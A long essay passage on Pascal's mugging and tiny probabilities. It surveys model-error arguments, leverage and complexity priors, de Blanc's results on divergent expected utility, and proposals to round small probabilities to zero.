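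Particle physicists allow for mistaken models to some extent. They usually call a result a discovery only if it exceeds five standard deviations, which luck alone would produce with a probability of 2.9 × 10^-7. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) explains that one reason for such a high threshold is that experimenters may not trust the statistical model. Passing the threshold isn't always enough. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) gives the example of the Hubble tension, a conflict between measurements of how fast the universe is expanding. It had passed five standard deviations, but physicists did not generally regard it as a discovery, partly because the errors might have been larger than estimated.

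Bailey's results are a good reason not to assume that calibration extends to levels where nobody has checked it, but they don't show that every tiny credence is too low. The errors he found came from particular mistakes in particular instruments, and a mistake can make one outcome much more likely while leaving another as improbable as before.

### What the rival models say

Ord and colleagues' formula needs a value for P(X given not A), the probability of the event if the argument is flawed. My figure of 10^-6 in the earlier example was arbitrary.

 

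If the calculated probability is 10^-20 and the chance of a flaw is 10^-3, the formula allows a total probability from about 10^-20 to about 10^-3, depending on how likely the event is if the calculation is flawed. The possibility of error makes the calculation less informative, but it doesn't tell us which probability to use instead.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that an error could just as well mean that the true probability is lower. They reply that when the calculated probability is extremely low, "practically any value" for the probability given an error will be higher. This is plausible for a collider, where critics had described several ways it might destroy the Earth, but it isn't true in general.

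For example, the chance that the random-digit generator will jam makes a run of 100 sevens far more likely. But it lowers the probability of a particular string of 100 mixed digits very slightly below 10^-100, because a jammed generator can't produce that string. Somebody might have rigged the generator to print exactly that string, but they could have picked any of the 10^100 possible strings. Since the probabilities of all the strings must add up to 1, doubt about which model is right can't raise every one of them above 10^-100.

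*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests a more limited rule. If an argument is only 99% likely to be sound, it can reduce a person's credence by a factor of 100 at most, however small the probability it arrives at, because she would return to her earlier credence if she found the argument was flawed. An instrument's error rate limits the likelihood ratio of a reading in much the same way. The rule doesn't limit how low her credence was before she considered the argument.

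The essay applies this to a creationist who calculated that a living cell had one chance in 10^4,478,296 of forming by accident, and concluded that God had almost certainly made it. The calculation assumes that the parts came together purely at random, which isn't how evolution works. Life is far more likely under evolution, so the creationist's number is useless as a credence, even though the arithmetic may well be right. The essay adds that this is not a general argument against extreme confidence, as the lottery example shows.

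The mugger's claim has to go through the same test. Suppose the target's picture of the world leaves no room for Operators of the Seventh Dimension, and he thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that this picture is badly wrong. Most of the ways in which it could be wrong, such as an undiscovered particle, wouldn't help the mugger. Say that one in a million of them would allow beings who can hand out happy days without limit, and that there is then a one-in-a-million chance that this stranger is such a being and will keep his word. The result is

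10^-3 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-15

Bostrom's Pascal should refuse the final offer only if his credence is below 10^-18, so with these numbers he should pay. If the last factor were 10^-12, the result would be 10^-21 and he should refuse. No data support either value of that factor. The one-in-a-thousand chance of error, which error rates might help to estimate, affects the result much less than the guesses about what the world would be like if he were wrong.

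The effect of a larger offer from the mugger also depends on the rival models. If an Operator can grant any finite reward as easily as any other, a larger promise is no less likely to be kept, and some promise will be large enough to make paying the better choice. If the rival worlds are finite and larger ones are less probable in proportion to their size, as in the 1/n rule, a larger promise gains the mugger little or nothing. Doubt about physics doesn't favour either kind of rival, so it helps the mugger only if the target already gives some credence to a world where larger promises are no less likely to be kept.

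Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can prove that it won't, but there is no plausible way in which it would, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. The target could say the same about the wallet, since an Operator might reward people who refuse to pay strangers. But the mugger has at least claimed that paying brings the reward, and for the chances to cancel, the target would have to treat that claim as no evidence at all. With a stake of 10^30 and a cost of 1, paying becomes the better choice once the probability of a reward for paying exceeds the probability of a reward for refusing by more than 10^-30, and nobody can compare rival pictures of the world that finely.

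## Who gains when the data cannot support a tiny probability

The target needs a credence below c/N to justify refusing. The mugger doesn't have to support any particular number, because he gets the wallet as long as the target's credence isn't that low. If the data can't support a credence below c/N, only the target is at a disadvantage, unless he can get a low enough credence from his prior or find another way to treat unsupported numbers.

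### A credence that cannot fall below the data

A target who keeps his credence at or above the data bound will pay the mugger if the promise is large enough. Suppose he has made one observation a second since the Big Bang and has never seen a particular kind of event. Laplace's rule then gives him a credence of about 2 × 10^-18 in that event. If the mugger asks for 1 unit and promises 10^30, paying has an expected value of about 2 × 10^12 units.

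A longer record of broken promises only raises the reward the mugger has to promise, and a shorter one lowers it. Someone who has seen 98 strangers break such promises has a credence of 1/100 by Laplace's rule, so he will pay for any promise of more than 100 times his money. Once he has paid and received nothing, his credence drops to 1/101. The mugger can then get him to pay again by promising slightly more than 101 times his money, and can repeat this every day with a slightly larger multiple.

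However, a target who applied the minimum consistently would also assign a probability of 2 × 10^-18 to there being a stranger who secretly rewards people for keeping their wallets, and the two possibilities would cancel out. The mugger's promise may still make his own reward slightly more likely, but the length of the target's record doesn't affect that difference.

### Bets until the end of the universe

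The mugger wouldn't need a data bound if something else kept the credence from being absurdly small. If the mugger promises N = 10^(10^(10^10)) lives, the target needs a credence below about 1/N. People who defend the mugger's arithmetic have two arguments that nobody can reasonably be that confident the promise is false.

The first asks the target to imagine betting once a second until the end of the universe, always on something he is equally sure of. He would surely have a reasonable chance of losing at least once. Yet this would be only about K = 10^(10^10) bets, which is tiny compared with N. If each bet has a probability p of losing, the probability of losing at least one is no more than Kp, whether or not the bets are independent. A target who admits to a 1% chance of losing one must therefore accept that

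p ≥ 0.01/K = 10^-(10^10 + 2)

At that credence, N lives are easily worth five dollars.

The calculation is correct, but it depends on the admission. The target would lose some of the bets if they were on street names or sums, but he could expect to win all K of them if each were against one ticket in a fair lottery with N tickets. So the argument shows that nobody can be this reliable about ordinary judgements, but it does not show that a judgement about the mugger's promise is an ordinary one.

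The second argument is about what would change the target's mind. Suppose that right after the mugger asks for money, a hole opens in the sky, an alien climbs out, and the mugger pulls the target through a portal. They spend several days saving lives together, just as the mugger promised. If this would convince the target, his initial credence in the mugger's claim can't have been too low.

Let M be the hypothesis that the mugger is telling the truth, H the hypothesis that the target is hallucinating, and E everything he experiences on the adventure. Bayes' rule gives

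P(M given E) / P(H given E) = [P(M) × P(E given M)] / [P(H) × P(E given H)]

If the target ends up thinking M more likely than H, this ratio is above 1. Since P(E given M) can't be more than 1, it follows that

P(M) > P(H) × P(E given H)

Suppose the probability of a hallucination is one in a million, and the target takes in a million bits a second for three days, or about 2.6 × 10^11 bits. Even if his brain were producing bits at random, it would produce exactly this record with a probability of about 10^-(7.8 × 10^10). His initial credence in the mugger must have been above roughly that level, which is far higher than 1/N. Yudkowsky's mugger relies on the same step when he asks his target to imagine the sky splitting open.

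But M combines two claims, that the mugger has strange powers and that he will use them to save N people. Nobody could count N people in a few days, so the adventure would look much the same if the mugger had the same powers but only a billion people to save. It is therefore hardly any evidence for the larger number. In one version of Yudkowsky's dialogue, the target sees the sky open and is willing to believe that the stranger runs the simulation, but not that five dollars will save a googolplex of lives. The argument therefore puts a minimum on the target's credence in the mugger's powers, but how quickly his credence may fall as the number of lives grows depends on his prior.

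### Naming a number first

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares the mugging to a game in which you name a number, then I name one, and the higher number wins. In a second version, you name n, then I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. This is the same game, since I win whenever m is greater than n. Few people would play either version if they had to go first, but Bostrom's Pascal goes first when he states his probability before hearing the offer.

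Baumann thinks it "extremely implausible" that the same probability could apply whatever the mugger promises. He also notes that the mugger didn't object when Pascal lowered his probability for the 20,000 livres. On this view, Pascal should wait to hear the offer and then choose a probability to match it.

The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use magic to produce a reward of any size, so Pascal's credence should depend on whether the mugger has magic, not on the size of the promise. If Pascal has credence ε that he has met an Operator who can grant any finite reward and keeps every promise, his credence in a promise of any size must be at least ε. For the probability to fall towards zero as Baumann wants, Pascal must give zero credence to unlimited power, or have some reason to think such power would rarely be used for him.

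In the dialogue by Hiller and Hasan, Pascal refuses to give odds in advance but agrees to give a function. The probability that the mugger will deliver x promised days of bliss is

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

Pascal gives a promise of one day a probability of about one in a billion, and no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2^x other people to promise Pascal the same x days, each at least as likely to deliver as the mugger. The total on offer grows exponentially with x, while Pascal's probability falls only in proportion to x. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would promise x days with a probability of 1/2^x, which exactly cancels the number of helpers, so his expected utility becomes an infinite sum that doesn't converge. He gives the story about the helpers a probability of only one in 10^18, but the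 sum still diverges when multiplied by that probability.

Pascal escapes by replacing x with 2^x in his function. The mugger calls this ad hoc, since Pascal seemed content with the first function until it would have lost him his wallet, and Pascal admits that he has no independent reason for the change. The first function penalised the days promised by one person, although the total number of days determined whether he should hand over his wallet. He could have given a better answer by applying the same penalty to the total from the beginning. The Boss's helpers would then have lowered his probability as fast as they raised the stake. He would still have needed a reason for the penalty, but not a new function for each new offer.

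### Can every offer have a nonzero probability?

Some people doubt that a function like Pascal's is possible. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the writer Gwern considers a mugger who might promise any whole number. Each of these infinitely many promises seems to deserve a nonzero probability. Gwern argues that the probabilities could add up only to 1 or to infinity, and that either sum would be ridiculous.

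This is a mistake. An infinite series of positive numbers can have any positive total, and

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

is a perfectly good set of probabilities for which number the mugger will name. There can't be a *uniform* distribution over all whole numbers, or one with a minimum above zero, but neither is needed here. Gwern's argument also adds up the wrong quantities. The chance that the mugger delivers if he promises 10 days and the chance that he delivers if he promises 20 are answers to different questions, and they don't have to add up to anything. To find the overall chance that he keeps his word, Pascal should weight each one by the probability that the mugger makes that promise. If every promise has a 10^-16 chance of being kept, the weighted average is 10^-16, not infinity.

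The same notes contain a more useful comparison of how fast the probability might fall as the promise grows. If it falls more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can always win by raising the offer. If it falls faster, he can split one large promise into a billion small ones, each plausible enough to accept, and collect a billion small payments before any promise comes due. Gwern therefore prefers a probability that falls exactly in proportion to the size of the promise. But splitting works only against a target who judges each promise separately. If the target considers the total that one mugger has promised, a billion small promises are as implausible as the large one they add up to.

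Under a proportional penalty, the target's credence in a promise of N times the cost is k/N, so the expected return from paying is k times the cost whatever N is, and he should refuse whenever k is below 1. He can estimate k from small promises. If three hundred strangers each promised a tenfold return and none came back, the probability that such a promise is kept is at most about 1%, which makes k at most about 0.1. With this rule, a record that anyone could collect is enough to justify refusing a promise of 3↑↑↑↑3 times the cost. But the record supports only the figure for tenfold returns, and the assumption that credence keeps falling in proportion from 10 to 3↑↑↑↑3 comes from the prior.

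### One person with power over 3↑↑↑↑3 others

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a penalty in an October 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. He proposed that what happens to vast numbers of people rarely has much to do with what a random person claims to control. He thought this more promising than others' proposal that worlds in which vast numbers of people suffer are improbable.

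Suppose N people's lives all depend on one person's choice. Before you know anything about your own situation, your chance of being the person who chooses, rather than one of the N, is about 1/N. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal’s Mugging* gives the chance of having the power to affect 10^n people as roughly 1 in 10^n. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Under this penalty, unlike a penalty on large worlds, the target of the mugging can believe that the universe contains 3↑↑↑↑3 people, as long as he doubts that they all depend on him.

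The penalty fits Yudkowsky's mugger better than Bostrom's, because Bostrom's mugger promises the happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky's version of the penalty can cover this case by counting events instead of people. In a life of 10^18 days, very few days can be ones on which all the others depend.

Gwern objects that the penalty makes ordinary responsibilities seem unbelievable. Trillions of people may eventually live in a climate that depends on what people do now, so each of us should apparently start out thinking it almost impossible that anyone alive today could affect global warming. Gwern adds that in an infinite universe, infinitely many people could have power over any given number of others, so the counting argument gives no answer.

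A person can overcome a penalty of one in a trillion with evidence that doubles the odds 40 times, so the first difficulty is less serious than it looks. Yudkowsky considers a future that could contain 10^80 centuries of life and whose fate depends on the hundred billion people who have ever lived on Earth. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at about 10^-68. Overcoming that takes about 226 doublings, which a person could get from looking around a room if almost nobody outside this early period has experiences like ours. So people can still believe that their choices matter to the planet, despite the penalty.

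It is less clear that the penalty justifies refusing the mugger. Yudkowsky imagines a target who assigns a probability of exactly 1/(3↑↑↑3) to the mugger's promise to save 3↑↑↑3 lives. Paying five dollars then saves one life in expectation, which the mugger calls a pretty good bargain. To refuse, the target needs the expected number of lives saved to be much less than one. He therefore needs reasons for doubt beyond the number of people involved, such as the ordinary reasons for thinking that a man in an alley is lying.

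### A prior that no evidence can overturn

The leverage penalty can set a credence so low, such as 1/(3↑↑↑3), that a human life contains too few observations to raise it anywhere near even odds. This is Yudkowsky's main objection to the penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*, and he illustrates it with a second example that involves no mugger.

In his story, the person who ignored the hole in the sky is a physicist. A few days later, a colleague shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data exactly. He works out that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Since people on Earth now could prevent this by destroying themselves, they would hold power over a googolplex of lives. His prior for that is about one in a googolplex, so he tells his colleague the equations must be wrong. It seems absurd for physicists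 to reject a well-tested theory because it would give their descendants too much computing power.

One reply is that the target can act on evidence that doesn't convince him. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. The target's credence rises from 1/(3↑↑↑3) to 10^9/(3↑↑↑3). Multiplying by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved, so he hands over the five dollars. His willingness to pay depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number the mugger names, which is roughly how a sensible person would behave. But he would be paying while thinking it practically impossible that he is saving anyone, and Yudkowsky admits to finding the reasoning suspicious.

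He prefers the target's other response, deciding that the prior was a mistake. For a false claim, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10^10 should turn up at most about once in 10^10 tries. So someone who gives a claim a prior of 10^-100 and then sees such evidence has either had a surprise that a well-calibrated agent could expect once in ten billion days or misjudged the claim, and the second explanation is nearly always better. This response seems sensible for someone who can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs, but it weakens the original refusal. If the hole in the sky would show that 1/(3↑↑↑3) had been the wrong prior, the target already has some reason to suspect that it is wrong, and even a small credence in a less extreme prior would be enough for the mugger's argument to work.

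### Discounting weak estimates

Holden Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, tries to derive the penalty from experience. Karnofsky criticizes donating based on rough calculations, which he compares to trusting a restaurant with three five-star reviews over one with 200 reviews that average 4.75.

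The website BeerAdvocate avoids this problem by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews with the average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review therefore gets about 3.8, and one with a hundred five-star reviews gets about 4.9. Karnofsky does the same with estimates of how much good an action would do. He combines the estimate with a prior, weighting each by the inverse of its variance, so the less reliable one counts for less.

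For the mugging, he assumes that experience gives the target a normal prior for the value of his actions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims that paying would have a value of X. The claim is so poorly supported that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

A mugger's promise of 1 is worth 0.5, a promise of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a promise of 10^30 is worth about 10^-30. Above 1, larger promises are worth less. Karnofsky thinks this matches common sense, since a threat against one person is more believable than a threat against 100, and much more believable than a threat against 3↑↑↑3.

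The result depends on both assumptions. If the error had a standard deviation of 1 whatever the mugger claimed, the adjusted value would be X/2, which grows with the claim. It is reasonable to assume a larger error for wilder claims, but the normal prior is harder to defend. It assigns a probability of about 5 × 10^-198 to an action being worth more than 30 standard deviations. Nobody sees enough actions in a lifetime to support that number, and Bailey's measurements showed that a normal distribution can be badly wrong even at five or ten standard deviations.

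Ord, who also wrote on mistaken risk arguments, replied in the comments that a normal or log-normal prior is often a good approximation but is the wrong distribution for the mugging. He didn't explain why there, but one reason is that the model may be mistaken. Suppose the target assigns a probability of 10^-15 to his normal prior being wrong about extreme cases and the mugger's estimate being accurate. Then paying is worth at least about 10^-15 × X, and the mugger can make this as large as he likes. Karnofsky regards this kind of calculation as the mistake he is trying to correct, because it replaces a proper adjustment with an arbitrary discount. But he avoids the discount only by treating the bell curve as certain, which is a very strong conclusion to draw from ordinary experience. GiveWell's advice about charities doesn't depend on the curve being accurate at such extremes.

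### Short names for enormous numbers

Another LessWrong post, *Pascal’s mugging and Bayes*, tries to get the penalty from the rules of probability alone. Let f(N) be the prior probability that giving a stranger money saves exactly N people, and assume that f never rises as N grows. The first N values are then each at least f(N), and together they can't exceed 1, so

N × f(N) ≤ 1

Before the stranger speaks, no promise of an exact number of lives can be worth more than one life in expectation. His request then multiplies the probability that he will deliver by at most the reciprocal of the chance that someone would make such a request. This factor might be less than 100 at a meeting of philosophers, where such requests are common, and it would be a few billion even if only one person in the world had ever thought of the trick. Since N × f(N), the expected value of a promise of N lives before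 he speaks, must approach zero as N grows, a large enough promise is worth almost nothing even after he makes it.

This is a neat argument, but the mugger can get around it by promising to save *at least* N people. Consider f(N) = 1/(N × (N + 1)), which always falls and adds up to 1. The probability of saving at least N people is then 1/N, and the expected number saved is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

which grows without limit. So it is not enough for f to fall faster than 1/N. It has to fall fast enough for the whole expected value to be finite, and nothing in the rules of probability requires that.

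The assumption that f never rises is also doubtful. A commenter on the post points out that 3↑↑↑↑3 is a round number, and that a simple set of physical laws could produce exactly that many victims more easily than an unremarkable number of similar size. He asks whether a company is more likely to sell for $1,000,000,000 or for $945,234,567. The post's author replies by asking which of the two a company is more likely to be *worth*, since prices cluster at round numbers only because people round them.

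The commenter's view follows naturally from a complexity prior like the one in Solomonoff induction. A story about 3↑↑↑↑3 people that takes 1,000 bits gets a weight of about 10^-301, while nearly all numbers of similar size have no short description and get far less. These probabilities can add up to 1, because there are fewer than 2^1001 programs of 1,000 bits or less. That rule limits how many numbers can have a probability of 10^-301, but not which ones. A complexity prior gives such probabilities to numbers with short names, including the very large ones a mugger would choose.

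Gwern's notes suggest that this is an accident of notation. Some languages have a short expression for 3↑↑↑↑3 and others don't, and Gwern proposes that the average length across all languages might be about 3↑↑↑↑3 itself. But any general programming language can imitate any other through a translator, so the shortest program for 3↑↑↑↑3 in a new language can exceed the shortest one in the old language by at most the translator's length. For the shortest program to be 3↑↑↑↑3 bits long, the translator would have to be about that long too. Such languages exist mathematically, but an average that counts them equally with ordinary ones abandons the preference for simplicity that the prior was supposed to express.

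### When expected utilities stop adding up

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved his theorem about undefined expected utilities for priors of this kind. His agent feeds whole numbers into an unknown function and cares about the numbers that come out. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

1. The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far.
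2. Each of these has a positive probability, and some computable rule gives a positive lower limit for it from the position of its program in a list of all programs.
3. The agent's utility is unbounded, and its absolute size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of trying any new input is then undefined, because the sum that defines it doesn't converge.

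The proof uses a function B(x), the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for the new input. De Blanc shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. He then builds hypotheses that fit all the past data but produce a utility at least as large as B on the next try. Under the second assumption, some computable function bounds the reciprocals of their probabilities. B exceeds that bound infinitely often, and each time, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1 in absolute value, so the sum of these products doesn't converge. Evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of these hypotheses remain after any finite set of observations.

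*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this to an agent who acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper limit that a program could find, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it also has no lower limit, the expected utility is undefined. An undefined result also undermines the mugger's argument, which relies on a calculation that favours paying.

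The later proof assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The assumption roughly fits Bostrom's Pascal, who wants happy days for himself, but not a mugger's target who cares about simulated people he will never see. De Blanc thinks the result might extend to some other utility functions. He suggests several ways to avoid the result, and a bounded utility function may be the simplest. An agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can compute.

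A leverage penalty avoids the theorem by breaking the second assumption. To find a lower limit for a hypothesis's probability, the agent would need to know how large a stake it involves, and for that it would have to run the program, which might never stop. Yudkowsky proposes using both penalties together. A hypothesis with a program of L bits and a stake of N gets a weight of 2^-L/N, so its contribution to expected utility is proportional to

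N × 2^-L/N = 2^-L

With a suitable programming language, the terms 2^-L sum to at most 1, so the expected utilities converge. The leverage penalty alone wouldn't make them converge, because each of the infinitely many possible values of N would contribute the same amount.

### Choosing a prior because it works

Critics call a prior like this dogmatic when the agent adopts it before seeing any evidence. They object that a reasonable person works out what is true before deciding what to do, whereas the mugger's target has noticed that he doesn't want to pay and adjusted his beliefs about the universe to match. Hiller and Hasan's mugger accuses Pascal of doing this.

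Defenders reply that everyone accepts Occam's razor on similar grounds. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every possible sequence of 100 flips was equally likely at the start, the next flip is still as likely to be tails as heads, because the two remaining sequences had equal priors. To learn anything about the next flip from the first 99, a person must start by favouring some sequences over others. Experience can't justify that preference, because we need the preference to learn from experience. If we may prefer simple hypotheses because we couldn't learn otherwise, perhaps we may also doubt claims of enormous stakes because we couldn't make decisions otherwise.

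One difficulty is that more than one prior is useful. A person could favour simple hypotheses in general but make an exception for one elaborate hypothesis, and she would still learn from nearly everything she saw. A penalty on large stakes also differs from a preference among sequences, because people can learn well without the penalty but couldn't predict the next flip without the preference. Targets with and without the penalty will expect the same results from coins, protons and strangers who promise to double their money. They will disagree about 3↑↑↑↑3 people outside the Matrix, where neither has any data.

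## Treating unsupported probabilities as zero

A target who can't defend a special prior can still refuse every finite offer by treating the mugger's probability as zero.

An agent might treat a probability as zero for two different reasons. In size-based rounding, she ignores an outcome because its probability is small, even if she knows exactly how small. In evidence-based rounding, she ignores it because her evidence doesn't distinguish its probability from zero. For example, a fair coin has a probability of about 8 × 10^-31 of landing heads 100 times in a row. A size-based rounder will probably ignore that outcome, but an evidence-based rounder won't if she has good evidence that the coin is fair. Size-based rounding is much older, but the argument about finite data supports only evidence-based rounding.

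### Negligible for a person, a planet or a universe

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace the idea of rounding probabilities to zero because they are small to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who described the St. Petersburg game. He wrote in a 1714 letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected". The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon later put the threshold at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which men of that age don't worry about. A player who ignores anything less likely will value the St. Petersburg game at 13 units, because the first 13 possible lengths add 1 unit each and the rest add nothing.

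An outcome below such a threshold was called "morally impossible". According to *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), "moral" in the late seventeenth century meant based on opinion or belief instead of exact reasoning. The paper gives the mathematician Émile Borel's example of a monkey that types out the Bible by hitting keys at random. This has a probability above zero, but nobody expects it to happen.

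Borel later proposed separate thresholds for one person, the Earth and the visible universe. The table shows each threshold multiplied by a rough number of opportunities for the event to happen.

| Scale | Threshold | Opportunities | Expected occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10^-6 | One a day for 80 years: 3 × 10^4 | 0.03 |
| Everyone on Earth | 10^-15 | One a day for 8 billion people for 80 years: 2 × 10^14 | 0.2 |
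| The visible universe | 10^-50 | One a second at each of 10^22 stars since the Big Bang: 4 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^-11 |

In each case the event will probably never happen, and the threshold falls as the number of opportunities rises. This looks much like the data bound because both depend on n × p, the number of trials times the event's probability. If that product is well below 1, the event will probably not occur in n trials, and the record of those trials will probably look the same as if p were zero.

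But the two differ when an agent knows something besides the record. Someone who understands coins knows that the chance of 100 heads in a row is above zero, even though she will never see it happen. The two also differ when the record is short. A doctor who has given a new drug to ten patients without a serious reaction can't tell from that record whether the risk is 1% or zero. She obviously shouldn't ignore a risk of 1%, and no version of Borel's thresholds would let her.

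Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should discount very small probabilities to zero however much is at stake. Otherwise, he says, we could needlessly end up poor and close to death. He would pay about $50 to play the St. Petersburg game, which puts his threshold between 1/2^50 and 1/2^51, or between one in 1.1 quadrillion and one in 2.3 quadrillion. Bostrom's Pascal has a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, which is below that threshold, so he could keep his wallet if he adopted it.

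One of Monton's reasons is that people only live once. Suppose a gamble has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1 million and otherwise loses $10. Its expected value is $990.01, a cent more than a sure $990. Someone who could choose millions of times would do slightly better by taking the gamble each time, but a person who can take it only once will almost certainly lose $10. This reason for caution applies to long shots in general, including those with known chances.

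### 1.9 billion deals that never pay

Sotala (2015), in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, derives a threshold from the length of a life. In his example, somebody offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and the target gives this a probability of 10^-21. The expected number of lives is then 10^79. Suppose the target could accept one such offer every second for the 60 years he has left, which is about 1.9 billion offers. The chance that none of them would ever pay off is

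(1 − 10^-21)^(1.9 × 10^9) ≈ 0.999999999998

Sotala thinks expected utility makes sense for a single bet because a person who always follows it will do well over many bets. That justification fails if even a lifetime of similar bets would almost certainly bring nothing. He therefore suggests ignoring a probability if multiplying it by the number of such bets a person can make gives less than 1.

He illustrates this with an agent who has 1,000 units of time and three possible actions. The first takes 1 unit, succeeds a third of the time and has an expected utility of 2, so doing it 1,000 times gives 2,000. The second takes 5 units, succeeds one time in a hundred and has an expected utility of 20, so doing it 200 times gives 4,000. The third takes 3 units and has an unimaginably large expected utility, but succeeds only once in 10^14 tries. In 333 tries, the expected number of successes is about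 3 × 10^-12, so the agent ignores the third action and chooses the second.

Sotala's rule depends on long-run payoff, not on evidence. Even if the 10^-21 came from a theory as well tested as the physics of radioactive decay, his target would ignore it. If the target expected to live another 40 trillion years, he would have time for more than 10^21 deals and would have to take the same offer seriously, despite having learned nothing new about the person making it.

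The threshold of 1 also rules out too much. If someone will meet a particular kind of deal only once, the expected number of successes is below 1 even when the chance is 90%, so the rule would ignore it. Sotala says that 1 is probably too high, since it would imply not wearing a seat belt, and that he doesn't know how to choose a better number. One commenter on his post objected that picking a lower number by hand just defines the mugging away. Another thought the principled choice was the threshold that gives a person the best median lifetime outcome. That might settle the number, but the rule would still only be one for doing well in a typical life.

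### What the evidence can resolve

Defenders of evidence-based rounding think that evidence can distinguish two probabilities only if they are far enough apart. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. On this view, if her evidence can't distinguish two probabilities, she may treat them as equal when she makes a decision. She can treat 0.50001 as 0.5 and, for the same reason, 0.00001 as 0.

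These defenders distinguish between chances within a known model and credences about which model is right. At a well-run casino, 18 of a roulette wheel's 38 slots are red, so the ball lands on red about 47% of the time. At an unfamiliar casino, a player might think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or rigged to land on black every time. Her credence in red is then about 24%, which combines solid knowledge of roulette with a guess about the casino. The mugger's probability is nearly all guesswork, because nobody has a model of the world in which one mugger in 10^16 keeps his promise.

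Monton calls such probabilities amorphous. Suppose a mugger promises $1 billion tomorrow for a wallet containing $1, and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he will pay. Perhaps a second mugger will offer $2 billion if you still have the wallet. If the chance of that is above one in 2 billion, you should keep the wallet. Nobody can judge probabilities this finely, and people could go on inventing remote possibilities like the second mugger, so Monton thinks we should ignore them all.

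Nicholas Smith defended rounding down in 2014 by arguing that every practical rule allows some margin of error. A builder's plan might call for a board 10.5 centimetres wide, give or take 2 millimetres, because a smaller error wouldn't make the building any better. But the size of a harmless error depends on what the board is for. With a stake of 10^30, replacing 10^-20 with zero changes the expected value by 10^10. The target may be unable to tell those two probabilities apart from his evidence, but the difference could still matter to his decision.

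Critics of rounding down often object that any threshold is arbitrary. Why ignore one in 10 billion and not one in a billion? Evidence-based rounders answer that the threshold is set by how finely the evidence lets us distinguish probabilities. But they still have to decide when two probabilities count as indistinguishable. Someone might be 75% confident that the second mugger's probability is above one in 2 billion, and it isn't clear whether that is uncertain enough to justify rounding. So the threshold is still somewhat arbitrary, though perhaps less than before.

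It also seems strange for the rules of rational choice to change at a particular probability. The evidence-based view doesn't require them to. Maximising expected utility may be the right rule at every probability, but below some probability an agent doesn't know enough to follow it.

Another objection is that rounding down leaves an agent unable to choose between two options that both fall below the threshold. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and she can have one of two free missiles, one with a one in a billion chance of success and the other with a one in 2 billion chance. She should obviously take the first, but a size-based rounder who has set both chances to zero has no reason to prefer it. An evidence-based rounder can reply that if she has no evidence about which missile is better, there is nothing to compare, and if she does have such evidence, she can stop rounding for this decision.

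The hardest objection is that small probabilities sometimes matter a great deal. Suppose an asteroid may kill everyone on Earth, and the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of stopping it is between zero and one in 900 million. Treating that chance as zero seems reckless. Defenders reply that when the evidence allows a range of probabilities, an agent may choose which one to act on for practical reasons. Here, they argue, she should act on one of the higher ones, because wasting a missile is much less bad than losing the Earth.

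This reply also helps the mugger. Losing a wallet is much less bad than losing 10^30 happy days, so by the same reasoning the target should act on a high number too. Defenders can say that the cases differ because the mugging also has remote possibilities that count against paying: refusing might bring the reward, or paying might bring a disaster. But the asteroid case has similar possibilities, since terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards us. The missile is worth firing because we understand how it could work. The target has no comparable understanding of Operators, though he does have the mugger's word that paying will bring the reward.

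### Acting as if the probability were zero

Zero is as precise as 10^-30. If the evidence available to the mugger's target can't distinguish between them, it doesn't support zero any more than it supports 10^-30. Someone who literally believed that the mugger's claim had zero probability would be claiming more certainty than someone who said 10^-300, and ordinary evidence could never change their mind.

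Defenders of rounding down therefore usually say that the agent only acts as if the probability were zero. She keeps her credence but leaves the outcome out of her calculation, as a physicist can ignore friction without believing that a surface is frictionless. If she later sees strong evidence for the outcome, she can raise her credence and include it again. This avoids dogmatism, but in the meantime she still has to act on an extreme probability.

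*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) lists some consequences of leaving out a state of the world. The agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one in that state. She will also refuse any bet on it. The target of the mugging wants to refuse the mugger's bet, but he would have to take the other side of it as well. Suppose someone offers him a penny to accept a deal in which all 8 billion people on Earth die if the mugger turns out to be an Operator. If he acts on a probability of zero, he should take the penny.

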